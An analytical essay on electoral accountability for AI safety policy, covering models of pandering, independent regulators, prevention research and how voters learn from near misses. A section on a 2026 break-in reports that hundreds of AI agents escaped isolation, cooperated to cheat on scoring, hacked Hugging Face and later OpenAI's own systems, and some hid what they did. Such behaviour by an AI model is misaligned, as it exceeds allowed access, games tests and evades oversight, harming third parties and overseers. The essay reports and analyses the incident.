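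The official's best choice depends on how likely the challenger is to be competent. If the probability is 40%, she wins with either policy unless voters learn that she was wrong, so she may as well do what is right. If it is 54%, she wins only if voters learn that she was right, which also favours doing what is right. But if it is 50%, she wins with the popular policy unless voters learn that it was wrong, and with the unpopular policy only if they learn that it was right. If voters then have less than an even chance of finding out, an official who cares only about winning will choose the popular policy even when she knows it is wrong.

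Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts likewise concluded that whether an executive panders depends on the challenger and on the chance that voters will learn the policy's consequences. Choosing an unpopular policy that serves the public can sometimes improve the executive's chance of re-election. They also found that an executive can have an electoral reason to choose a policy that is unpopular and bad for voters, so choosing an unpopular policy is poor evidence of an executive's courage.

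Shotts and Scott Ashworth studied a model with news media that try to be accurate but sometimes err. Snyder reports that better media usually reduced pandering. An official with a sound but unpopular policy may fear that commentators will wrongly condemn it, and choose the popular policy to be safe. Media that criticise her only on overwhelming evidence can leave her freer to choose the sound policy. AI testers who announced confident verdicts on thin evidence could frighten officials in the same way.

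Justin Fox and Shotts combine both kinds of uncertainty in *Delegates or trustees?*, where officials differ in competence and in their policy preferences. Voters who care most about competence encourage officials to act as trustees, because officials get results by using their judgement. Voters who care most about shared views encourage them to act as delegates, because officials look like-minded when they vote as their constituents would. Fox and Shotts found that voters are most likely to select for competence when they have little doubt about politicians' policy preferences.

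Many American politicians had only just taken up AI in 2026, so voters were quite unsure where they stood on it. A voter who is unsure has good reason to treat a legislator's vote on the testing bill as a sign of whose side the legislator is on, and the legislator has good reason to vote the way voters want.

The timing of a policy can also be evidence of an official's competence. Gibbs and Shaver (2026), in *Dynamic Policy Development and Implementation*, modelled officials who choose when in their term to introduce a policy. Competent officials wait until they have a well-designed version and introduce it at once. Incompetent ones never have one, but sometimes introduce a bad version anyway, especially late in the term, when voters won't expect results before the election. Policies introduced early are therefore better on average. But the difference shrinks when even good policies take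 a long time to show success, as AI safety laws would, so voters could learn rather little about such a law's quality from its date.

### Students playing politicians

These models assume that voters draw careful inferences and that politicians anticipate them. Jonathan Woon, a political scientist at the University of Pittsburgh, has tested whether people behave like this. In a 2012 experiment, he found that voters mainly rewarded and punished politicians for their past performance. Rational choice theory implies that they would instead choose whoever would serve them best in future. Such retrospective voting gives officials a reason to produce good results if voters can see them.

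In a second experiment, *An Experimental Study of Electoral Incentives and Institutional Choice* (Woon, 2014) hid the results from voters and tested Maskin and Tirole's model directly. Woon recruited 110 people, mostly undergraduates, for eight sessions. In each of 30 rounds, a computer randomly paired a "politician" with a "voter", and people took turns in both roles. The popular policy was right 60% of the time, and the politician was congruent 80% of the time. The voter saw which policy the politician chose, but not whether it was right, and then decided whether to re-elect them. Voters earned 100 points if the policy was right and another 100 if they ended up with a congruent politician. The second payment stood in for a second period.

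Politicians in five of the sessions earned 25 points for choosing the policy they were meant to prefer and 175 for winning re-election. In the other three sessions they earned 50 and 150. In theory, both versions should have made every politician pander.

Voters behaved roughly as the theory predicts, but were less strict. They re-elected 87% of politicians who chose the popular policy and 55% of those who chose the unpopular one, whereas strict voters would have re-elected none of the second group. This 32-point gap made pandering worthwhile in the sessions where re-election was worth seven times as much as the policy, because the expected gain was 7 × 0.32, or about 2.2 times the policy's value. Where re-election was worth three times as much, the gap was 30 points, so the expected gain was 3 × 0.30, or 0.9 times the policy's value, which was slightly too little to make pandering worthwhile.

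Most politicians didn't pander in either version. When the unpopular policy was right, congruent politicians chose the popular one only 19% of the time. Of the participants, 59% never pandered and only two did so at every opportunity. When Woon asked people to explain their decisions, just 8% mentioned that the popular policy would get them re-elected.

This experiment is better evidence about voters than about politicians. The students playing politicians had at most an hour's practice, while real politicians may have fought elections for twenty years with advice from pollsters. Even the students changed their behaviour as they learned the game. In the sessions with the larger reward for re-election, congruent politicians facing an unpopular right answer pandered in 11% of early rounds and 25% of late ones. Over the same period, voters grew stricter with politicians who chose the unpopular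 policy, re-electing 63% of them at first and 47% by the end.

Woon then let participants choose who should decide in a round that could earn them a large bonus. On average, an unaccountable official would earn a voter 160 points, a pandering politician 140 and a referendum 120. Half the participants chose the unaccountable official in the sessions with the larger reward for re-election, compared with only 24% in the other sessions. Most people who kept the elected politician said this option was familiar or had worked for them before, and just over half of those who chose the referendum wanted control over the outcome. Some of them had probably misjudged the odds, but wanting control isn't a mistake, and an official who proposes to take AI policy away from elected politicians should expect to find people who want it.

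Fear of defeat doesn't seem to drive real legislators' votes either, since Matsusaka found no reliable link between competitive elections and agreement with constituents. The legislators may have voted on principle, or they may have thought that no single vote was likely to lose them their seat.

### Pandering on the testing bill

In 2026, the safety side of the testing bill was the more popular by a wide margin in national polls, so electoral pressure would push officials to support the bill. A legislator who had learned that the tests miss most dangerous models would pander by voting for it, while one who had learned that the tests work could follow both judgement and opinion. If opinion later turned against testing, a legislator who had learned that the tests work would pander by voting against the bill.

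The pressure to follow opinion may also be weak. In the models a single decision settles the election, but very few voters chose a candidate because of AI. If a legislator's vote on the bill changed her chance of re-election by three percentage points, she would pander only if another term were worth more than 33 times as much to her as doing what she thinks right. Because AI matters so little in elections, most officials have a lot of room to use their own judgement.

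The need for re-election can also lead officials to favour donors. If an AI company's money could change a legislator's chances of re-election by ten percentage points, and voters' views on AI could change them by three, her wish to stay in office would pull her towards the company. Maskin and Tirole mention campaign contributions only as something later work might add to their model.

The similar promises that candidates made in the 2026 campaigns can be good or bad news, depending on why they made them. Maskin and Tirole model promises that winners have to keep. If candidates will promise anything to win, promises just extend pandering into the next term. If candidates promise only what they would want to do anyway, voters can learn which option is better by counting promises. Maskin and Tirole assume that most candidates are congruent, meaning they share voters' interests, so with enough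 candidates the option that more of them promise is very probably the right one. Politicians' growing support for AI safety is therefore evidence that safety laws are a good idea only to the extent that the politicians would have wanted those laws without the polls.

Officials in their last term are in the position of the model's second period. President Trump could not stand again and Senator Tillis was retiring, yet they disagreed over calling the danger a hoax. Both fit the prediction that officials with no election ahead follow their own views, and the two men show how little the prediction says about what those views will be. (Two cases would fit many other theories as well, and a president who can't run still has a party to think about.)

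### An independent AI regulator

An appointed regulator with a secure job could refuse to approve a popular model, or approve an unpopular one, without worrying about re-election. She would also have more reason to study the evidence than a politician who intends to do the popular thing, because that politician would base the decision on opinion polls rather than test reports.

Maskin and Tirole make this precise by assuming that becoming informed takes effort, c. An unaccountable official will study the issue when (1 − p)G is more than c, where G is the value of her legacy, because without studying she would follow the popular view and be right with probability p. If p is 0.55, she will accept effort equivalent to up to 45% of the value of her legacy. A congruent politician who faces re-election must also consider that studying might lead her to an unpopular conclusion. With the same p,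 if studying takes effort equivalent to a tenth of her legacy, she will study and act on what she finds only if another term is worth less than about 78% of that legacy to her.

A regulator may also protect people whom the majority would harm. In another version of the model, the majority knows what is best for itself, but its choice may hurt a minority much more than it helps the majority. Maskin and Tirole find that unaccountable officials do best when such harm is likely or very large, elected politicians in the middle range, and referendums when the danger is small. Foreigners and people not yet born have even less electoral weight than the minority in the model, so the case for insulating regulators from elections looks stronger for them. But the regulator would still have to take their interests into account, which a secure job does not guarantee.

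Voters could not remove a regulator who turned out to want something different from them, perhaps because AI companies or campaigners had captured her. The table gave politicians and regulators the same chance of being congruent. If that chance is 0.6 for politicians and voters are nearly guessing, with p at 0.55, a regulator does better than a pandering politician only if her own chance is above 0.575. Capture that lowered her chance from 0.6 to 0.575 would therefore be enough to erase the advantage.

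Studies that Maskin and Tirole cite suggest that how officials are chosen affects what they do. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate found lower household electricity prices in American states that elect their utility regulators. Besley and Abigail Payne found that workers file more discrimination charges in states where judges face re-election, and attributed this to judges' incentives. Neither finding shows which officials make better decisions. Low electricity prices are popular, but a regulator can keep them low by letting utilities put off repairs. An elected AI regulator could similarly win votes with fast approvals.

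A regulator with some influence over policy may serve voters better than one with none or one with the final say. Lodato, Mavridis and Vaccari (2024), in *The Unelected Hand?*, modelled a politician who proposes a policy and a bureaucrat who can sometimes replace it. Either may be good, sharing voters' preferences, or bad, serving a special interest. Good politicians avoid policies that would make them look captured, even when those policies are right, so that they can stay in office and make better policy later. If a bureaucrat is likely to override them next time, they gain less by staying in office and have less reason to pander now. But if bureaucrats have too much influence, policy will be decided by people who may be bad. In some cases voters therefore do best when bureaucrats have intermediate influence, and this can hold even when bureaucrats are more likely than politicians to be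 bad.

Lodato and colleagues show that even good bureaucrats will sometimes go along with a good politician's pandering to get that politician re-elected. A head of AI testing who admired the president might keep quiet about a bad decision shortly before an election for the same reason.

Politicians may also create a regulator to avoid blame. Fox and Jordan (2011), in *Delegation and accountability*, identify conditions in which legislators gain plausible deniability by handing a decision to an expert agency. In some of these cases, voters would be better off if legislators had less freedom to delegate. For example, Congress could pass a testing bill that required an agency to block "unreasonably dangerous" models but let the agency decide what that phrase meant. Members could then take credit for safety and blame the agency for every delay.

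Maskin and Tirole favour unaccountable officials for technical decisions whose results voters learn slowly, and elected officials for the most important decisions. The testing bill fits both descriptions, so their advice on AI seems to conflict. They also think unaccountable officials should have less discretion than elected ones. Dividing the work would follow most of their advice. Legislators could vote on which dangers to test for and how much risk to accept, where voters' views matter most, and the regulator could decide whether a particular model meets that standard. Legislators would find it harder to disown a standard they had to put in the law.

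### Where the models fit AI badly

Officials rarely face just two options. A legislator who wants credit for AI safety can vote for a bill with a strict threshold, or for one with the same title and a threshold so lenient that no AI system will ever fail it. Most voters will notice only that the bill passed. Voting for the lenient bill is probably the most likely form of pandering on AI, and a theoretical model with one popular option and one unpopular option can't represent it.

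The official in Maskin and Tirole's model also knows the answer, at least once she has made the effort to find it. But a senator can't learn the chance of an AI takeover, however much she reads. Suppose an official's information is right only three-quarters of the time. With π at 0.6, a congruent official makes the right decision with probability 0.75 and a noncongruent one with probability 0.25, which gives 0.55 overall. That is no better than voters who are nearly guessing, and referendum, politician and regulator all score 1.1. The case for leaving AI to an expert regulator therefore depends on how good the experts' information is.

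Adding up right decisions also assumes that the country survives a wrong one. If a mistake in either period is fatal, the country must get both decisions right. With p at 0.7, a referendum does so 49% of the time, a pandering politician 42% and an unaccountable official 60%. The unaccountable official had the lowest total in the table but now has the best chance of avoiding disaster. She is either right both times or wrong both times, while voters can be right once and wrong once, which is now fatal.

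This would be a poor reason to appoint an AI regulator for life, because it depends on her never making an honest mistake or changing her mind about whose interests to serve. If the first decision were the only one that could be fatal, the referendum and the pandering politician would each have a 70% chance of avoiding disaster, and the regulator would have a 60% chance. If voters learned from a catastrophe that the decision was wrong, there might be no later election in which to dismiss whoever made it.

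## How can voters judge officials on a disaster that did not happen?

Retrospective accountability works fairly well for road repairs, because voters can see the state of the road and remember who promised to mend it. They have much less evidence for judging a policy against AI catastrophe, because they can see what it cost but not what would have happened without it.

Suppose legislators vote on the testing bill early in a four-year term, and the danger is either real or imaginary. The table shows what voters will have seen by the next election.

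| | The danger is real | The danger is imaginary |
|---|---|---|
| Officials pass the bill | Costs and delays, and probably no disaster | Costs and delays, and no disaster |
| Officials reject the bill | Usually no costs and no disaster, because even a real danger may take years to strike. Occasionally, a catastrophe | No costs and no disaster |

When no disaster happens, voters cannot tell whether a bill prevented one or guarded against nothing, so successful prevention looks wasteful. They also cannot tell whether an official who rejected the bill correctly dismissed a false alarm or was lucky. Only a catastrophe would reveal the difference, and after the most extreme kind, there might be no voters left, or their elections might no longer decide anything.

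### How little a quiet term shows

Invented figures, chosen to fit the earlier ones, illustrate the size of the problem. Without testing, the chance of a catastrophe each year is 1 in 100 on an alarmed view and 1 in 5,000 on a relaxed one. Testing would halve the chance in either case, so the bill is worth its cost only if the alarmed view is right. A voter at first considers the two views equally likely.

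Officials reject the bill, and four years pass without a catastrophe. The chance of this was 0.99⁴, or about 96.1%, on the alarmed view and 0.9998⁴, or about 99.9%, on the relaxed one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the alarmed view is right is now

0.961 / (0.961 + 0.999) ≈ 0.49

The voter should therefore move from 50% to 51% confidence that the officials judged correctly. At this rate, it would take more than 220 quiet years to bring the voter's confidence in the alarmed view below 10%. If the officials had passed the bill, four quiet years would have lowered that confidence only to 49.5%.

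A catastrophe would raise the voter's confidence in the alarmed view to about 98%, but even if that view is right, the chance of a catastrophe during the term is only 4%. Forecasts of higher risk are easier to check. If a forecast put the danger at 10% every year, four years with no testing and no catastrophe would lower the voter's confidence in it from 50% to about 40%.

A voter who worries slightly less after each term without a disaster is reasoning correctly, even if the people who are alarmed are right. Benoît and Dubra (2007) argue in *The Problem of Prevention* that when people take too little care before a disaster, they have often calculated rationally, and that good experiences can contribute to this lack of care when people understand the risk poorly.

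### Votes for relief but not for preparedness

Floods and hurricanes give researchers far more data than AI does. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For nearly every county, they matched the vote share of the president's party with federal disaster spending and the damage from natural disasters over the previous three years. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. They compared each county with itself over time, allowing for national swings, to see whether the president's party did better when the government had spent more there.

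Disaster relief spending won votes for the incumbent party. Raising it from $1 to $10 a person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the party's vote share, and Healy and Malhotra estimated that each extra vote cost around $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

Yet preparedness saved far more than it cost. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles, or about $6.7 million, was associated with a 0.105% fall in damage in the next cycle, worth about $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore saved about $7.37 by the following election. Flood defences keep preventing damage after that, so the total saving was about $15 per dollar, assuming 4% interest and 6% depreciation a year. Governments probably choose the most urgent projects first, so the next dollar would save less than the average one. The federal government nevertheless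 spent only $195 million a year on preparedness, compared with $3.05 billion on relief.

Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations. Voters gave no more credit for preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so uncertainty about which president to thank was probably not the main problem. Spending in the last year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, so voters were not simply forgetting. Relief spending won votes only when it went directly to individuals, which suggests that voters care more about a cheque than a public good. But Healy and Malhotra had no measure of media coverage and could not check whether voters had heard about the preparedness projects.

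Voters should find it harder to judge officials on preventing AI disasters than on preventing floods. Floods recur, and voters can compare a town that has a levee with one that doesn't. But they can't compare their country with an otherwise identical one where the testing bill failed. The nearest AI equivalent to disaster relief might be compensation for victims of AI-assisted fraud, and an official could win more votes by spending money on that than on testing.

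### Whether voters are short-sighted, suspicious or uninformed

Gailmard and Patty's *Preventing Prevention* (2019) showed that rational voters could behave much like the myopic voters Healy and Malhotra described. In its model, voters cannot observe politicians' motives. Voters are certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than is good for the electorate, but re-elect them at very high rates and would punish an incumbent who spent more.

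A much simpler invented example shows how suspicion could have this effect. Suppose 80 of every 100 officials are honest, and the other 20 would use a large safety programme to enrich their friends. Such a programme is worthwhile one time in ten, and voters can't tell when. If honest officials propose it only when it is worthwhile and dishonest ones always propose it, the proposals will come from 8 honest officials and 20 dishonest ones. An official who proposes the programme is only 29% likely to be honest, compared with 80% for a challenger, so voters should choose the challenger. Officials of both kinds therefore keep their programmes small, and voters have no reason to replace them, even though everyone knows the country will sometimes go unprotected.

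With AI, voters might suspect that a legislator wanted testing contracts for a friendly company, or rules that only the largest developers could afford to follow. Letting an independent body award the contracts might remove that suspicion, while more evidence of danger would not.

A later study, *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), challenged the idea that voters undervalue prevention. It drew on surveys of 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors seeking re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's rating 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

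Both studies could be right, because the survey told respondents what each governor had done, whereas many real voters never find out. Gilens and colleagues suggest that this lack of information may explain why prevention wins so few votes. If so, an official who wants to pass the testing bill should publicise what it does before concluding that she must override short-sighted voters.

Respondents gave up nothing by supporting an imaginary governor, and they were not a random sample of the public. As a check, Gilens and colleagues looked at 11 disaster prevention measures that state legislatures had put to voters since 1990. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put to voters. The sample is small, and some of the votes followed a recent disaster, but voters will pay for prevention when asked directly.

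Legislators may be underestimating voters. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* reports a survey experiment in which the public was as interested in preparedness as in relief, but state legislators said they were less responsive to attentive voters on preparedness than on relief. Publicizing preparedness could help win votes. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave communities grants and involved local businesses and leaders in preparing for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did better in participating counties than elsewhere, though Healy and Malhotra warn that other differences between the counties could explain this.

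Governments had prepared badly for COVID-19. In the 2021 survey, majorities even of Republicans and of people with little trust in government said the government should have spent more on preparing for a pandemic. By 2023, support for more spending on disaster prevention had fallen by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, but people still put prevention ahead of relief. These answers show what people wanted from officials after the pandemic, but they don't show that anyone had won votes by preparing for it.

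Concern can also fade quickly after a disaster. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two questions were different, which exaggerates the fall but probably doesn't explain all of it.

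### When nobody can show that prevention was unnecessary

Elections can also encourage too much prevention. *To Act or not to Act?* (Fishman and Klunover, 2020) models an official who cares only about re-election and must decide whether to take costly measures against a disaster. A competent official knows the chance that the disaster will happen if she does nothing, while an incompetent one knows only the average chance.

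If the official does nothing, voters always learn whether the danger was real, because the disaster either happens or doesn't, but if she acts, they learn this only with probability 1 − y. Fishman and Klunover give the example of a floodgate. If it holds back all the water, voters can't tell whether there would have been a flood, but if it lets a harmless amount through, they can see that it was needed.

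Suppose first that voters judge only by results. If a competent official does nothing, she wins unless the disaster happens, so her chance of re-election is 1 − p′. If she acts, she wins if voters never learn the truth or if they learn that the danger was real, so her chance is y + (1 − y)p′. (Voters who learn nothing give her the benefit of the doubt, because competent officials in this model act when the danger is high.) She therefore does better by acting when p′ is greater than

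(1 − y) / (2 − y)

An official acts only when the disaster is more likely than not if voters always learn whether her measures were necessary. If they never learn this, she acts against even the slightest danger, because nobody can show that the measures were unnecessary.

Voters would rarely learn whether AI testing had prevented a catastrophe, so the model might seem to predict too much testing. But the chance of a catastrophe in any one term may also be low. If that chance is 1%, an official will do nothing as long as voters have slightly more than a 1% chance of learning the truth. The model also assumes that an election follows the disaster. The worst disasters might prevent one, which would remove much of the official's electoral reason to fear them.

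Voters do worse when they try to judge an official's competence as well as her results. An incompetent official has no private information, so she makes the same choice whatever the real danger. If competent officials sometimes chose differently, voters would treat the incompetent official's choice as a sign of incompetence and reject anyone who made it. Incompetent officials would then switch to the other choice. In the only stable outcomes, either every official acts or every official does nothing, so voters lose the benefit of competent officials' knowledge.

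### Near misses

A near miss can give voters evidence that a precaution worked. In September 2026, a security executive told a Senate hearing about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system had directed the attacker towards the network that runs the plant and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), the attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Whoever insisted on that change can cite the failed attack in defence of their decision.

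People often take the wrong lesson from a near miss. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier 2015) quotes research by Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people who interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger and take greater risks afterwards. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace safety specialists, explains the same researchers' distinction between "resilient" near misses, in which good work prevented the accident, and "vulnerable" ones, in which luck did. The categories describe how people see an event, so two people can classify the same event differently.

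The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented near miss involving AI agents. OpenAI had set thousands of agents hacking exercises, some of which were impossible by mistake. Agents that should have been isolated from one another began to communicate and look for ways to cheat, and some broke into Hugging Face's systems. The non-profit evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked.

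This is strong evidence for some limited claims. Hundreds of agents can cooperate on a project nobody gave them. Some will continue after recognising it falls outside their task, and some will try to hide what they have done. A leading AI company can also fail to contain its own agents.

The incident is much weaker evidence that AI agents would cause a catastrophe. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to hurt people or seize power. METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or how training had produced the behaviour.

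People can also read the incident as evidence of either resilience or vulnerability. The company investigated, invited outsiders in and took the main model out of use, which may reassure some people. But the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR did not know why so many had ended then. OpenAI reported that agents went on to compromise its own infrastructure during the following week. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers thought that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable.

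The less likely the incident would be if the larger danger were small, the more it should change a voter's mind. Suppose an incident like this has a 60% chance of happening during a term if the alarmed view is right and a 20% chance if the relaxed view is right. A voter who began at 50% should then be 75% confident in the alarmed view. But if the chance under the relaxed view is 50%, the voter should move only to about 55%. Someone who has always expected AI agents to be clumsy and troublesome, but not catastrophic, can reasonably treat the break-in as confirmation of that expectation.

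Near misses could also make quiet terms more informative. If the chance of a near miss during a term is 60% when the alarmed view is right and 20% when it is wrong, a term without one should lower confidence in that view from 50% to 33%. A term without a catastrophe lowers it by only one percentage point. This works only if incidents become public. If half stay hidden, a term with no reported incident lowers confidence only to 44%. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, warned at the hearing that many incidents might never be reported. Even for the Hugging Face break-in, first impressions were badly wrong. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had thought one or two agents were responsible.

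OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributed the break-in mainly to an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. A bill that requires tests only before release would not have covered that model. An official could therefore cite the break-in as proof of danger while supporting a bill that would not have stopped it.

### What politicians made of the break-in

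Politicians responded quickly. Members of the House had unveiled a "kill switch" bill by 23 July (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September Senator Hawley opened an investigation, writing that Americans "deserve to know the details of what went on" (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). He called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" and cited warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Members of both parties demanded information from the company (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*).

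At the hearing on 30 September, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, called recent incidents "our warning shots". Senators who heard the same testimony still disagreed about slowing development, and more facts about the break-in would not have settled their disagreement over China. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, worried that China would not slow down too. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let rogue agents operate unchecked in its economy.

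A crisis shows voters how officials cope. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) argues that events outside an official's control can affect her re-election even when voters are rational and don't blame her, because such events change what voters can learn about her. But if voters can't separate bad luck from bad policy, elections may simply punish officials for misfortune. *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* (2025) traces this worry through earlier research.

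Responding well to an event also doesn't show that an official judged the risk well beforehand. A senator who gave a fine speech after the break-in may have ignored the danger until then, much as a president can win votes by sending relief to a town that he left without flood defences. Voters need a record from before the event to assess an official's earlier judgment.

### Published reasons and scored forecasts

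An official can create such a record by publishing her reasons on the day she decides, which makes it harder to invent better ones later. Suppose she votes against the testing bill because she thinks testers will miss most dangerous models. If testers then catch four out of five models that researchers have deliberately made dangerous, voters can see that she was wrong without waiting for a catastrophe. Governor Newsom's veto message also made a checkable claim about the danger of small, specialised models.

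Officials who must explain their decisions can most easily evade judgment by being vague. If an official says only that she "weighed the risks carefully," nobody can prove her wrong. She can also give several reasons so that at least one holds up, or publish respectable reasons while acting on a donor's wishes. Requiring her to say what evidence would change her mind would make it harder to be vague, but it would not reveal the donor's influence. For that, voters need records of her meetings and the contributions she receives.

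Forecasts are harder to reinterpret. Under the Brier score, a common way to grade them, an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the forecaster's penalty is the square of the difference between that number and the forecast. If the event happens, an official who gave it an 80% chance gets a penalty of 0.04, and one who gave it a 20% chance gets 0.64.

Scoring officials' forecasts of the catastrophe itself is useless. After a year without a catastrophe, a forecast of 1 in 100 scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 1 in 5,000 scores almost zero, so voters can learn practically nothing from the difference. Officials would have to forecast more common events, such as whether testers will find a dangerous ability planted in a model, whether a developer will report a serious incident, or whether testing will delay a release by more than three months.

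Suppose each event on a list of 20 has a 60% chance of happening. An official who forecasts 60% every time can expect an average Brier score of 0.24, while one who forecasts 20% can expect 0.40, and lower scores are better. If the events are independent, the better forecaster will be ahead after all 20 about 94% of the time. Voters would learn far more from these scores than from a term without a disaster, though skill at forecasting incidents may not carry over to a catastrophe with no precedent.

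Officials could pick questions that are easy to forecast, so somebody else should choose the questions. Officials could also forecast accurately and then vote for whatever is popular. Nobody can score the most important forecast, of what would have happened under the policy that officials rejected.

### Independent inquiries

An inquiry can stop a company or an official from controlling the facts. METR's investigation of OpenAI shows the value of outside access, but also how much an inquiry can depend on the organisation being investigated. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over several visits and received about 1,300 records of AI agents' actions and reasoning. But METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions in advance, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where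 the report noted it.

The investigators couldn't question the main model. They didn't have time to read the full records, so they relied heavily on another OpenAI model, which had itself taken part in the break-in. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admitted that it worried its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry had affected some judgement calls, though it stood by its findings. METR disclosed all this, so readers can take it into account.

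A trustee under scrutiny could use similar limits to protect herself. She could set narrow questions, appoint friendly investigators or schedule the report for the week after the election. She could also have the inquiry examine something other than officials' decisions. METR's questions were about AI agents and Hawley's investigation was about OpenAI, so neither was designed to establish whether Congress should have acted sooner. A standing body that chose its own questions would be harder to influence.

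Inquiries also tend to follow failures, so they rarely document successful prevention. The standing body could report every year on the attacks that safety measures stopped as well as those they missed. Voters could then credit officials for precautions such as changing a default password in Monterrey. Officials could still avoid scrutiny by cutting the body's budget, which voters might not notice.

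### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces legislators to defend a safety law again. If the date falls a few months before an election, voters also get a recent recorded vote to judge them by. Officials can avoid that judgment by setting the date just after the election, or by putting the renewal into a large spending bill that few members will vote against. Renewal can also become routine, as it has with the US national emergency over Iran.

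Expiry dates have a drawback for preventive laws. If the law works, several quiet years will make it look unnecessary just as legislators are deciding whether to keep it. New Orleans had a similar problem without an expiry date. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's flood defences. The completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, and Katrina struck before the work was finished. Legislators deciding whether to renew the testing law would therefore need better evidence than the absence of disasters, such as the number of dangerous models that testers had caught.

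A decision to do nothing does not expire, so legislators who let the testing bill die never have to vote on the subject again, even if the evidence changes. A legislature could fix this by requiring a recorded vote every two years on whether to regulate the most capable models. Its leaders could still evade the rule by offering a bill so badly written that every member has a good excuse to reject it.

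### Explaining and answering questions

In Mansbridge's terms, published reasons mostly provide narrative accountability. An official has to tell a consistent story but can choose what to leave out. Deliberative accountability involves questioning, which makes omissions harder to hide. Gallego's question about China is a small example. Anyone who argues that a pause would help China is assuming that China would let its own developers race ahead, and should be able to explain why it would.

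An official can evade deliberative accountability by not showing up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined an invitation to the September hearing, according to Hawley. Altman does not hold elected office, but politicians also avoid scrutiny by choosing friendly interviewers and limiting meetings to supporters. At hearings, senators mostly ask questions rather than answer them. It might be better for legislators to face randomly chosen constituents who have spent several weekends studying the evidence and can ask follow-up questions.

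She could still refuse to answer by saying that test results are confidential, which would sometimes be true. A few members of the opposing party could read the material in private and tell the public whether it supported her account, though they would have their own reasons to call it unconvincing or, if they had voted the same way, to agree with her.

Few voters would watch such a session, so most would hear about a bad answer only from journalists and rival candidates. When hardly anyone bases their vote on AI, rivals may prefer to talk about grocery prices, and an official who expects this has little reason to fear the questions.
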